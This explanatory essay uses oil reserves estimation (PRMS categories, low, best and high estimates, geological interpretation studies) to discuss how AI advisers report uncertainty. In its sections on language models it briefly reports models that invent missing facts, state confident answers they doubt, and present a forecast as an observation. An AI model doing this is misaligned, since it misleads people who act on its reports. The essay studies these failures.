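# What oil and gas reserves estimation teaches about how AI systems should report uncertainty

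## Estimating an oil field from a few wells

Reserves estimation is the part of petroleum engineering that predicts how much oil or gas a field will yield. Companies use the estimate to decide whether a field is worth developing, lenders use it to value reserves offered as security, and stock-market regulators require listed companies to publish a version of it. Estimators usually have to produce it years before production can confirm it, using data from a few wells and an underground image made with sound waves. Efforts to standardise the definitions of reserves began in the 1930s. The profession now has agreed methods for stating a range, setting out rival geological explanations and submitting an estimate to an outside reviewer, and there is a record of how well some of these methods worked.

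### What the estimator has to go on

An oil reservoir is a body of rock with oil in its pores, usually with water in the pores below and a layer above that oil cannot pass through. According to the US National Academies, its essential characteristics are its abilities to hold fluid and to transmit it. Porosity is the share of the rock's volume that is pore space, and permeability is how easily fluid moves from pore to pore. Oil rarely fills the pores completely, so the estimator also needs the oil saturation, which is the share of the pore space that oil fills.

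Engineers can reach the reservoir rock only through a well. Drillers can bring up cylinders of rock, called core, for the laboratory, and they lower instruments down the hole to make recordings called logs. Logs measure saturation indirectly. Water in the pores conducts electricity and oil does not, as course notes from the University of Leeds explain, so engineers can estimate the proportions of water and oil from the rock's electrical behaviour.

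These measurements are good, but they do not reach far into the rock. Most producing wells are four to twelve inches across, and most logs respond to rock only six to twelve inches beyond the wall of the hole, according to the National Academies' *Reservoir Characterization*. By those figures, two wells in a 1,000-acre field sample between one part in 3 million and one part in 16 million of the reservoir. Pyrcz, Gringarten and colleagues, in *Representative Input Parameters for Geostatistical Simulation*, put the share much lower, at less than one trillionth of a typical reservoir. The estimate depends on what one counts as measured, but the difference hardly matters to the estimator.

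The sample is also biased, because companies drill where they expect good rock. Pyrcz and colleagues show the effect with data from the North Cowden field in West Texas, where 62 wells have an average porosity of 8.4%. When they picked 37 of those wells, oversampling the best corner of the field, the average rose to 9.4%. Giving less weight to wells that are close together brought it back to 8.4%. That correction works only if some of the wells were drilled into poor rock, and an estimator with two wells often cannot tell whether either was.

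Seismic surveys provide information about the rock between wells. A source at the surface sends sound into the ground, boundaries between rock layers reflect part of it, and the travel times of the echoes give the shape of those boundaries. A survey can cover the whole field, but its resolution is limited. It can distinguish the top of a bed from its base only if the bed is at least about a quarter as thick as the dominant wavelength of the sound, according to Search and Discovery, an online journal of petroleum geology. In a worked example from the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, AAPG (2009), the wavelength is 97 metres and the echoes give correct thicknesses down to about 19 metres, but many beds worth producing are thinner than that.

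The National Academies put the smallest body of rock that a conventional surface survey can image at roughly 100 feet in each direction. More importantly here, they note that the survey does not directly measure porosity, permeability or saturation, so someone has to infer them. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) argue in *What do you think this is?* that because geological data are so limited in extent and resolution, interpreters must rely on their previous experience and a limited set of geological concepts.

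### The volumetric formula

Before a field has produced anything, the standard calculation multiplies the size of the container by the share of it that is oil, and then by the share of the oil that will come out:

**Recoverable oil = A × h × φ × S ÷ B × R**

| Term | Meaning | How well early data fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A, area | Extent of the oil-bearing rock, seen from above | Poorly: it depends on the seismic map, on faults and on the depth at which oil gives way to water |
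| h, thickness | Average thickness of the productive rock | Well at the wells, poorly between them |
| φ, porosity | Share of the rock that is pore space | Well at the wells, by extrapolation elsewhere |
| S, oil saturation | Share of the pore space that holds oil | Well at the wells, by extrapolation elsewhere |
| B, formation volume factor | Barrels of oil underground that make one barrel at the surface; above 1, because dissolved gas escapes on the way up | Usually well, from a laboratory test on a fluid sample |
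| R, recovery factor | Share of the oil that the planned wells will bring up | Poorly until the field has produced for some time |

The terms up to and including B give the in-place volume, which is all the oil in the rock, and multiplying by R gives a forecast of production. If area is in acres and thickness is in feet, the result must be converted to barrels, at 7,758 barrels per acre-foot. An acre-foot of rock with 20% porosity, 70% oil saturation and a formation volume factor of 1.25 holds about 870 barrels of oil, measured at the surface. With a recovery factor of 30%, about 260 of those barrels would be produced.

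Because the terms multiply, modest errors in the same direction compound into a large one. An estimator who overstates each of the five terms other than B by 10% will overstate the result by 61%.

The industry's rulebook, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), or PRMS, lists the main uncertainties in the in-place volume, including the geometry of the reservoir, its division into separate compartments, the limits of the trap that holds the oil, and the position of the boundary between oil and water. Most of these affect the estimates of area and thickness. The estimator must base the recovery factor on similar fields or computer simulation, and must also assume what will push the oil towards the wells. PRMS treats the result as a range, which should narrow as data come in, but does not always.

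Volume estimates still have sizable errors after drilling. An AAPG article on ExxonMobil's record across 553 exploration wells and 204 development projects gives a median volume error of 40% for successful exploration wells and 20% for developments.

### The example field

The example throughout is an invented oil field. Two wells have found oil in what looks like the same sandstone, and one seismic survey covers the area. The seismic image of the sandstone is disturbed between the wells, which could indicate a fault, a fracture along which the rock has slipped. A fault there might or might not block flow.

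If oil can cross the fault, the two wells drain a single connected body. Otherwise there are two bodies, each needs its own wells, and the depth at which oil gives way to water may differ between them. The seismic image cannot show whether the fault blocks flow, because that depends on permeability, which the survey does not measure. Well logs cannot show it either, because they measure only the rock within a foot or so of the hole.

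A well test is the best hope of showing whether a reservoir is continuous over a large area. Engineers let the well flow, then shut it in and watch the pressure recover. A longer test probes farther from the well. But long tests are expensive, and those in the example field were short. Hart Energy's *Reserves and petrophysics* notes that companies often settle for short tests, which are less convincing evidence of continuity.

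Experience gives some reason to favor the more pessimistic reading. PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online handbook, reports that production forecasts from computer models were frequently too high, largely because real reservoirs were more varied and more divided into compartments than the models assumed. *Estimation of Primary Reserves of Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Condensate*, by Harrell and Cronquist, quotes the industry's 1997 definitions, which PRMS has since replaced. If a fault appeared to cut off an area, those definitions placed its oil in one of two categories weaker than "proved", the most certain category.

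### Two ways for a range to be wrong

Suppose the estimator gives a range for the example field and an 80% probability that the field's total production will fall within it. We will learn very little from that single outcome about whether 80% was the right number. We can judge the estimator only by looking at many fields, and we need four terms to explain how.

*Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges. If an estimator gives ranges for 50 fields and 30 of the true values fall inside their ranges, coverage is 60%.

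*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The estimator gave those 50 ranges as 80% ranges, so 40 of them should have contained the outcome, but only 30 did. They would have been well calibrated as 60% ranges. The same test applies to single statements. If someone gives each of 20 faults a 70% chance of blocking flow, about 14 should block it.

*Overconfidence* means giving ranges that are too narrow for their stated probability. An estimator who says 80 to 120 million barrels when the evidence supports a range no narrower than 60 to 140 is overconfident, even though both ranges have the same midpoint.

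*Optimism* means shifting an estimate's range in the hoped-for direction, however wide the range is. If the evidence supports 60 to 140 million barrels and the estimator says 100 to 180 million, the range has the right width but is 40 million barrels too high.

The table shows how each fault affects the score over 100 fields with 80% ranges, assuming the true values follow a bell curve centered on the middle of a correct range. The narrow ranges are half the correct width, and the shifted ranges are so high that they start where their middle should be.

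| Ranges | Truth below the range | Truth inside | Truth above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Too narrow | 26 | 48 | 26 |
| Shifted upwards | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Too narrow and shifted upwards | 74 | 23 | 3 |

The overconfident estimator and the optimistic one have almost the same coverage, 48% and 49%, so telling them apart requires checking whether the misses fall above or below the ranges. Widening the ranges corrects overconfidence, but an optimist who only widens them will still overestimate the amount of oil, even though more outcomes will fall inside the ranges.

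### How a language model comes to state a confidence

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces both the answer to an engineering question and the words "I am 80% confident" this way. This procedure doesn't guarantee that answers with that label are right 80% of the time.

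In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence a model states reflects more than the token probabilities of its answer. They gave trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and intervened on its internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before any request for a rating could have influenced the computation. Pushing that activity up or down moved the confidence that the model later stated. Transplanting activity from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated figure, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The activity at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 10% for token probabilities. So the model forms something like an assessment of its answer as it finishes it, and reports that assessment when a user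 asks.

The assessment can be badly off. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions that two small open models got wrong with high confidence, and traced the inflated confidence to a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting those components in one of the models cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11. Both models have 3 billion parameters, which is tiny beside current systems, and inflated confidence may not arise in the same way in larger models.

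Larger models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models that were current early in the year on 200 four-choice questions, and scored each model on the squared distance between its stated probability and the outcome. Five models scored worse than they would have by picking answers at random and always giving a probability of 25%. The best models were underconfident on questions they could answer only by guessing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They gave a probability of 25% but were right more often than that.

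Unlike a trivia question, which comes with all the evidence it will ever have, a reserves estimate rests on partial evidence that may grow. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) comes closest to studying that situation. Its opening example is a patient who has been tired for two months and seems short of iron, until further blood tests point to celiac disease. By the paper's criteria, a model's confidence should match the chance that its answer is correct given the available evidence, and should change by the right amount when the evidence changes.

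A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence it has. For example, a diagnostic model might be right 30% of the time from the patient's history alone and 90% with the full set of tests. If it gets equal numbers of both kinds of case and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding whether to order the tests. A reserves estimator who gave equally wide ranges after two wells and after twenty would have the same defect.

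Li and colleagues trained models to match their confidence to how often they answered correctly when different pieces of evidence were removed from the same problems. This reduced the squared error of the confidence by up to 60% compared with models without this training. The problems were medical diagnoses and factual questions with known answers, so the result does not show that a model can give a sound range for a quantity nobody has yet measured.

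An AI adviser must do the same if someone gives it the two well logs and the seismic survey and asks how much oil the example field will yield. An AI adviser here means an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that answers a technical question on which someone will act. The files settle only part of the answer. Like the geologist, the adviser has to fill in the rest from general knowledge of other fields, and its reply will read equally smoothly whichever source a sentence relies on. Reserves estimators have worked under these conditions for decades and have sometimes checked how accurate their estimates were. The question is which of their reporting habits an AI adviser could usefully adopt, and what evidence there is that this would make its answers more reliable.

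## Stating what is being estimated

How much oil the example field will yield depends on whether anyone develops it and how much oil comes out if they do. PRMS separates these two questions by classifying every estimate on two axes. The vertical axis is the *chance of commerciality*, the chance that a project goes ahead and reaches commercial production. The horizontal axis is the range of quantities the project could recover. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' glossary also has a separate word for each, defining "risk" as the probability of loss or failure and "uncertainty" as the range of possible outcomes.

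### Whether there is a project

The vertical axis has three main classes.

| Class | Has a well found the oil? | Is the project commercial? | Labels for low, best and high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Yes | Yes | 1P, 2P, 3P |
| Contingent resources | Yes | Not yet | 1C, 2C, 3C |
| Prospective resources | No | Not yet | 1U, 2U, 3U |

Reserves must be discovered, recoverable, commercial and still in the ground. To meet the commercial test, the company needs a workable development plan, a market, a realistic prospect of finance and permits, and a firm intention to start, normally within five years. An estimator who applies this test using probabilities must put the chance of development at 90% or more, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System (PRMS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2022), from the committee that maintains the rules.

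Two wells have found oil in the example field. If the company has not decided to develop it, the field has contingent resources and no reserves, however good the rock is. If the seismic survey also shows a similar structure a few miles away that nobody has drilled, any oil there is a prospective resource. A high probability of finding oil does not count as a discovery. When a questioner asked the committee whether an undrilled accumulation could count as discovered if 99% of the wells in similar structures nearby had succeeded, the answer was no.

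Oil can change class without any change in the geology. If forecast prices fall far enough, a producing field can drop from reserves to contingent resources. A company's decision to develop a field turns contingent resources into reserves but adds no information about the geology. PRMS therefore requires the range of technically recoverable quantities to stay the same unless there is new technical information.

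### Why a 20% chance of 100 million barrels is not 20 million

For a prospective resource, the chance of commerciality is the chance that drilling finds oil multiplied by the chance that the company then develops it. If an undrilled structure has a 40% chance of holding oil and a 50% chance of development after a discovery, the chance of commerciality is 20%. If the best estimate, given success, is 100 million barrels, multiplying it by 20% gives 20 million barrels, which the industry calls a "risked" quantity.

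The figure of 20 million barrels is a misleading description of this structure. There is an 80% chance of no production, and success would probably bring several times 20 million. A platform built for 20 million barrels would be the wrong one in nearly every case. Readers also can't recover the probability and volume from the figure. A 20% chance of 100 million barrels, a 50% chance of 40 million and a certain 20 million all have the same expected value, but they call for different decisions.

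The committee therefore requires companies to report the unrisked low, best and high quantities. Companies may add a risked figure, but only alongside the unrisked ones and both chances used to calculate it.

Risked figures are more useful for a company with many prospects. Ten independent structures like this one would yield 200 million barrels between them on average. Even then, there is an 11% chance that all ten fail.

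### Low, best and high

Now suppose the company has approved the development, so the estimates for the example field count as reserves. PRMS defines each of the three estimates by the chance that actual recovery will equal or exceed it. The barrel figures here are invented.

| Estimate | Chance of recovering at least this much | Total, million barrels | Category added at this step | Amount added, million barrels |
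|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (P90, 1P) | At least 90% | 60 | Proved (P1) | 60 |
| Best (P50, 2P) | At least 50% | 95 | Probable (P2) | 35 |
| High (P10, 3P) | At least 10% | 140 | Possible (P3) | 45 |

The labels 1P, 2P and 3P are running totals of proved, probable and possible reserves, and the two sets of terms are easy to confuse. A reader who takes "possible reserves of 45 million barrels" for the high case will underestimate it by 95 million barrels. A company that adds the three categories and announces reserves of 140 million barrels has published a number that the field has only a 10% chance of reaching. Lee (2018), in *Oil and Gas Reserves Reporting*, quotes guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. Under that guidance, a company that has made separate single-value estimates of the three categories should not add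 them into one total, because they differ in certainty.

The notation P90 is also ambiguous. In PRMS it is the low estimate, the amount with a 90% chance of being equalled or exceeded. In statistics the 90th percentile is the high estimate, the amount that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, and some Norwegian petroleum studies use that convention. If an AI adviser replies "P90: 140 million barrels", the reader can't tell whether the chance of at least 140 million barrels is 90% or 10%. The phrase "a 10% chance of at least 140 million barrels" is slightly longer but has only one meaning.

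Even "best estimate" needs a definition. PRMS uses the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, but the committee notes that some companies use the mean for their own purposes. Large outcomes pull the mean upwards. If a field is equally likely to yield 50, 60, 70, 80 or 240 million barrels, the median is 70 million and the mean is 100 million.

### "Reasonable certainty" and the 90% rule

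Proved reserves have two definitions, and the estimator's method determines which one applies. An estimator who calculates a probability distribution must choose a figure with at least a 90% chance of being met. Many estimators instead use the deterministic method, which takes a single value for each input and produces a single answer. Their proved figure must have "reasonable certainty", which PRMS explains as "a high degree of confidence that the quantities will be recovered".

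PRMS says that deterministic estimates have no defined probabilities, although the 90% guideline influences how people make them. It also says that deterministic and probabilistic methods should give comparable results for the same project, and that estimators should be ready to explain any material difference. But a reader who sees only "proved reserves: 60 million barrels" cannot tell whether anyone calculated a 90% chance. An AI adviser that describes itself as "highly confident" creates a similar problem, because nobody can check the calibration of that phrase until someone attaches a number to it.

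PRMS uses "reasonable certainty" only for quantities. For the project itself, which is on a separate axis, it uses "reasonable expectation", which means high confidence that development will proceed.

### A date and one set of conditions

Every reserves estimate has an *effective date*, and the estimator must take into account all the data relating to the period before it. The number means little without the date, because reserves are what remains to be produced. If the example field has best-estimate reserves of 95 million barrels on 1 January and produces 8 million during the year, it will have 87 million the next January without any change in the estimator's view of the field. To find out whether that view has changed, one has to compare the *estimated ultimate recovery* at the two dates, which is past production plus remaining reserves.

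The estimate also depends on prices, costs, taxes, contracts and the development plan. PRMS calls these the defined conditions and requires the low, best and high estimates to use the same set. It forbids "split conditions", meaning a different set for each estimate. If an estimator calculated the low case with oil at $50 a barrel and the high case with oil at $90, the range would combine uncertainty about the rock and about the market, and readers couldn't separate the two. Estimators may test other prices, but only in separate calculations. According to Lee, SEC staff likewise tell companies to use the same price for unproved reserves as for proved ones.

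The rule covers the project as well as the price. One questioner proposed a low case with one well connected to another company's facility, a best case with five wells connected to the same facility, and a high case with eight wells and a new facility. The committee allowed the number of wells to vary between cases, but not the facility, because nobody had decided to build or pay for a new one. A development with a new facility would be a separate project with its own estimate.

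Two honest estimates of one field's reserves on the same date can differ because they assume different conditions. PRMS normally uses the company's forecast of future prices. The SEC requires an average of prices on the first day of each month over the past year, unless a contract sets the price. After a sharp fall in the oil price, a company could have substantial reserves by the SEC's method and few by its own forecast, or the reverse, even if both estimates assume the same geology.

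### What revisions should look like

The SEC and PRMS define proved reserves similarly. ISVA Oil and Gas Consultancy (2021) compared the two definitions and classed "reasonable certainty" as the same in both, but the SEC requires oil to be "economically producible" while PRMS requires it to be "commercially recoverable". But the US regulation, in the eCFR's *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*, adds that as data come in, a reasonably certain estimate of ultimate recovery should be "much more likely to increase or remain constant than to decrease".

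The 90% rule makes the low estimate likely to rise as evidence comes in. Suppose the estimator's uncertainty about the field is a bell curve, with the low estimate at its 90% point. If production eventually reveals the true amount, it will be above the low estimate nine times in ten. If new wells only halve the uncertainty, a correctly recalculated low estimate will rise about 77% of the time. The best estimate should not be expected to drift in this way, because an estimator who expects to raise it next year should raise it now.

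The revision test doesn't require waiting decades for a field to stop producing. A company whose proved figures fall as often as they rise has probably been reporting something closer to best estimates. A very large cut, like Shell's in 2004, is a stronger warning. The same test would work for an AI adviser that re-estimates the same quantities as evidence arrives.

### For and against a deliberately cautious figure

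Proved reserves are deliberately cautious, and the best argument for this caution comes from lending. A bank that accepts reserves as security loses money if there is too little oil but gains nothing extra if there is more than expected, so it needs to know how much it can count on. PRMS recognises that financing may require a conservative estimate. A demanding standard also protects investors, because the managers who report reserves usually benefit from a high number and the standard leaves them less room for optimism.

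The objection is that most decisions aren't like the bank's. A company that sizes its pipeline for the low estimate will probably build it too small, and if it judges projects only by their low estimates, it will turn down good ones. Under PRMS, companies normally use the best estimate to decide whether a project is justified, because it is considered the most realistic figure.

Caution also accumulates when nobody labels it. If a geologist, an engineer and a manager each take 20% off to be safe, the final figure is 51% of the original, and the person who receives it can't tell. The rules allow this because they require a low estimate to have *at least* a 90% chance of being met, and even an estimate of zero barrels meets that requirement. Someone who wants to check calibration has to read the rule as meaning exactly 90%.

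A field that will probably make money can have zero proved reserves if the project is worthwhile at the best estimate but would lose money at the low estimate. The company then reports 2P and 3P reserves but no proved reserves, and the committee encourages a footnote that gives the low quantity and explains the zero. Without the footnote, a reader could conclude that the wells had found almost nothing.

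A cautious figure does little harm if it has a label and a best estimate beside it. The SEC moved in this direction in 2008. Its rules had allowed companies to disclose only proved reserves, and the revised rules let them disclose probable and possible reserves too. An AI adviser should likewise label a cautious figure and give its best estimate beside it, rather than lower its only number without saying so.

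### What an AI adviser's answer should separate

Suppose someone asks an AI adviser for the reserves of the example field before the company has approved a development. The question has a false premise, since the field has no reserves yet. Any number above zero would be a wrong answer to the question, even if the calculation behind it was excellent. A reply on the PRMS pattern would look something like this:

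> As of 1 June, the field has no reserves, because the company has not approved a development. If it builds the eight-well project in the current plan and oil sells for $70 a barrel, there is a 90% chance of recovering at least 60 million barrels, a 50% chance of at least 95 million and a 10% chance of at least 140 million. I put the chance that the project goes ahead at 60%, mainly because the partners have not agreed to fund it.

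To write this, a model has to detect a false assumption in the question. Researchers have tested this skill and the ability to detect when a question lacks necessary information.

In the broadest test, *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises, some had no known answer, and some left out a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted the information before the final question in ordinary problems, to compare a model's behaviour on the same problem with and without the facts it needed.

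A model passed if it held back from a definitive answer by asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty or answering only part of the question. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Within the same family, larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Another language model did the marking and agreed with human markers 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also long out of date.

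*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) helps explain the failures. It found that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem can't be solved, but don't decline to answer it. If so, requiring a line about the premise might help, because the model would have to report something it already represents. *AbstentionBench* offers some support for this, as it found that a carefully written standing instruction made models abstain more often. Kirichenko and colleagues doubted, however, that the instruction fixed the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

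Newer models still have trouble in technical subjects. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models on 350 open-ended questions about quantum computing and another 350 with false premises. One false premise was that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring numbers, solves all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems. Models got credit only if they rejected the premise.

| Model | Ordinary questions, % correct | False-premise questions, % correct | Gap, points |
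|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.4 | 64.9 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.7 | 65.7 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4 | 61.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 57.7 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 56.3 | 8.1 |

Models with more knowledge of the subject were generally better at detecting false premises, which is more encouraging than the 2025 result on model size. But even the best missed about a third of them, and the gap did not shrink as the models improved. Part of the gap may come from the questions themselves, since the two sets differ in more than their premises. Stronger models have since replaced all five, so the scores illustrate the problem but don't measure its current size.

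Dates and conditions also cause errors. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a question about whether any AI system would reach 90% on a coding benchmark by June 2025. GPT-5.4, with access to web search, answered "Yes". Its evidence was that published scores had reached about 85% by early 2025 and were rising fast, which made 90% "more likely than not". This is one example, not a measured rate, but the model reported a forecast as though it were an observation, a mistake that a reserves estimator would recognise. A better answer would have given the 85% score, its date, and a probability of reaching 90% by June.

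Telling models to challenge more premises has a drawback. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of premises makes models worse at answering questions in general. Mistaken objections could also outnumber correct ones and become a nuisance. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions have a false premise, and an adviser catches 80% of those but also objects to 10% of the sound questions. It will make 40 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models seldom abstained wrongly, but their benchmark was built around unanswerable questions. In an engineering office, where most questions are sound, a larger share of the objections would be mistaken.

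The PRMS pattern may reduce this drawback, because the adviser can give a probability that the premise holds and a range that applies if it does, instead of choosing between answering and refusing. An engineer who knows that the partners agreed this morning to fund the project can ignore the 60% and still use the range. None of these tests asked models for an answer in that form, so it is unknown whether they can supply both the probability and the range accurately.

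## Listing rival explanations of the same data

An estimate of 60 to 140 million barrels for the example field depends on how the estimator interprets the geology. Suppose the estimator assumed that oil can cross the fault, then varied the porosity, thickness and other terms of the volumetric formula to get that 80% range. The range doesn't account for the chance that the fault is sealed. If that chance is 30%, and a sealed field's production would have a 10% chance of falling inside the range, the range has a 59% chance of containing the true figure (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%).

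Running the model thousands of times with different porosities doesn't account for the possibility that the fault is closed, because it is open in every run. Bentley, Oxlade and Ringrose (2017), in *Resource vs. Decision Models and Supervised Clustering*, warn that on a bad day such an exercise is "just a way of being wrong 5000 times". An estimator can instead write down several explanations of the data, called scenarios, and calculate a separate range for each. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much competent people disagree about the data.

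### One image, 412 interpretations

Bond and colleagues use the term *conceptual uncertainty* for the range of concepts that geoscientists could apply to one data set. To measure it, they needed an image whose geology they knew, so they modeled a stack of flat layers on a computer. They stretched the layers until they slipped along a fault, then squeezed them so that the same fault moved back the other way, a sequence geologists call *inversion*. They then calculated the seismic image that this structure would produce and printed it on paper. In 2005 and 2006, they asked 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities to draw one interpretation each.

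Only 21% of participants recognised inversion anywhere in the image, and 23% marked all three main fault strands. The most common answer, from 26%, was thrusting, which involves squeezing but no earlier stretching. Most participants (62%) also marked an area with almost no data, and many of them labelled it as gas or as rising salt or mud, although the model had only a small fault there.

The 21% figure understates how well the participants did, because the researchers counted as misses the 32% of answers whose setting they could not identify. Without those answers, 31% found inversion. Bond and colleagues also accept that several other interpretations of the image were geologically sound, but each participant had to pick one.

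People with more than 15 years' experience missed inversion as often as students did, 76% of the time. Two of these veterans marked the same features near the top of the image as faults. The specialist in thrusting called them thrust faults and the specialist in stretching called them extensional faults, but the model had no faults there. Across the whole group, though, specialism had only a weak effect, as 29% of thrust specialists saw thrusting compared with 27% of everyone else.

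How people worked mattered more. Bond and colleagues counted how many of five techniques each person used: tracing rock layers, marking features such as faults, drawing straight lines for faults, adding labels, and writing or sketching an explanation.

| Techniques used | Participants | Share who found inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 13% |
| 2 | 202 | 25% |
| 3 | 31 | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% |

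*Structural model creation* (Bond, Johnson and Ellis, 2015) summarises a 2012 reanalysis covering 184 participants with a background in structural geology. Working out how the structure developed over time stood out as a technique. Eighteen participants had left some sign of doing this, such as a series of sketches, and 17 of them found inversion. The reported odds ratio of about 40 implies that roughly 30% of the other specialists did. Experience also predicted success among the 184, apparently because experienced people were more likely to use good techniques.

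These comparisons can't show that the sketches caused the success. People who sketch may be more careful in general. They also leave more for a marker to read, and unclear answers earned no credit. *Uncertainty in geoscience interpretation* (Macrae, 2013) provides better evidence from a workshop experiment with 49 industry geoscientists and a control group. In that experiment, considering the geological evolution caused people to produce more valid interpretations. Macrae also surveyed more than 700 geoscientists and scored their answers against those of six reference experts. Experience helped, but less than techniques that involved thinking about geological time. However, agreeing with six experts is a weaker test than matching a known structure, because the experts could share a mistake.

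Experience may increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. Clare Bond told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that more experienced people were more willing to identify and label features, whether or not they were right.

### Changing the data

The borehole study by Bond and colleagues used the same buried structure but replaced the seismic image with 11 boreholes on an otherwise blank page. Of 19 geoscientists, 69% found inversion. The researchers suggest that people filling in a blank space had to consider whether each line they drew made geological sense, while people given a seismic image tend to trace what is already there. They recommend showing interpreters the boreholes first and the seismic image later.

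Other explanations are possible. The boreholes came with the rock units and faults already identified, which made them much easier to interpret. The two groups also differed in experience. Most of the 19 people in the borehole group worked in mining, and 26% of the group had mainly worked on rocks deformed more than once. In the seismic group, only 2% named inversion as their main setting.

Even people who agree that there is a fault can disagree about where it is. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of seismic image quality on fault interpretation uncertainty*, asked 196 people to draw the major fault on a real 31-kilometre seismic section from the Gulf of Suez. At the bottom of the image, the outermost answers were about 15 kilometres apart. Some participants saw a version made from the same data, but with depth on the vertical axis instead of the sound's travel time. The conversion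 had lowered the contrast, and at the base of this version the middle half of the answers spread over twice the width it did in the travel-time version.

The experiments show that one expert's interpretation can be a poor guide to the next expert's, but they don't measure how often companies get the geology wrong. The 2007 participants saw one two-dimensional image with hardly any context, worked alone and couldn't test their answers. A professional usually knows where the data come from and can consult colleagues or ask for more data. Context can also mislead, since someone who knows that an image comes from the Gulf of Mexico will expect to see salt.

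### Why the first model sticks

The participants gave a single interpretation because the exercise asked for one. Companies often choose to give only one. Bond, interviewed in *Recognize conceptual uncertainty and bias*, thinks most interpreters know that other models could fit their data but still build just one. Most then find it hard to come up with another. This is a form of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to an initial idea.

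A column from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes geoscientists "falling in love" with a model as they build it. The model becomes the *base case*, the version everyone treats as normal, and people underestimate the uncertainty because they stay close to that version. Lowering and raising the base case's porosity by 10% gives a low case and a high case, but both have the same geological faults in the same places.

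The division of labour makes this worse. *Reservoir Modeling*, an article in the society's magazine, JPT, explains that each specialist picks a most likely scenario and hands it to the next specialist, who builds on it. If four specialists each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the finished model has a 24% chance of being right throughout, even though each of them made the best available choice.

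### Scenarios first, models later

*A practical approach for applying Bayesian logic*, by Smalley, Walker and Belvedere, describes a company considering whether to develop an extension to an offshore field that had been producing for more than a decade. Appraisal drilling in the extension found water in one place at a shallower depth than oil in another. Oil floats on water, so something was dividing the rock into compartments.

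Before building any detailed model, the team listed everything that might be responsible. It brought in experts from outside the region, who had no stake in the project and were less attached to the existing view of the field. They came up with 12 scenarios of four kinds: slumping of soft sediment soon after it settled, faulting, barriers laid down with the sand, and later chemical changes that clogged the pores. Each scenario had a simple drawing so that everyone pictured the same thing. Each team member then estimated the scenarios' probabilities alone, so that no one would follow the most senior person in the room, and the organisers averaged the results.

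Next, the team rated how likely each of 21 pieces of evidence would be if a given scenario were true, using green, yellow or red. The organisers later converted these colours to 1, 0.7 and 0.1. They multiplied each scenario's probability by its number, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This is a simple version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

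Suppose that in the example field, a sealed fault and an open one each start at 50%. Engineers then produce from one well for several months, and the pressure in the other doesn't change. If that result is green for a sealed fault and red for an open one, the probability of a sealed fault rises to 91% (0.5 ÷ 0.55). Evidence that is green for both doesn't change the probabilities, however much it cost. Before buying data, a team should ask which scenarios could not easily explain each possible result.

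| Scenario for the example field | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A fault that blocks flow | Producing from one well does not lower the pressure in the other |
| A fault that oil can cross | The pressure in the other well falls, and a sharper seismic image shows broken layers |
| No fault, only noise in the image | The pressure in the other well falls, and a sharper image shows unbroken layers |

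A pressure test can't distinguish between the last two scenarios, but a company that only wants to know how many wells to drill may not need to distinguish between them. Scenarios are worth listing separately when they would lead to different forecasts or decisions.

### A favourite that lost its lead

In the offshore case, slumping at first seemed the most likely explanation. After 19 pieces of evidence, the leading explanation was large faults just too small for the seismic survey to show, with a probability of 0.45. The company then obtained a reprocessed version of the seismic data with better resolution. It still showed no such faults, but it did show a patch of disturbed rock above a scoop-shaped surface, which a slump might leave behind. The probability of the fault scenario fell to about 0.1, and those of two slumping scenarios rose to about 0.4 each. If the team had kept only the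 leading explanation after 19 pieces of evidence, it would have discarded the two it ended up preferring.

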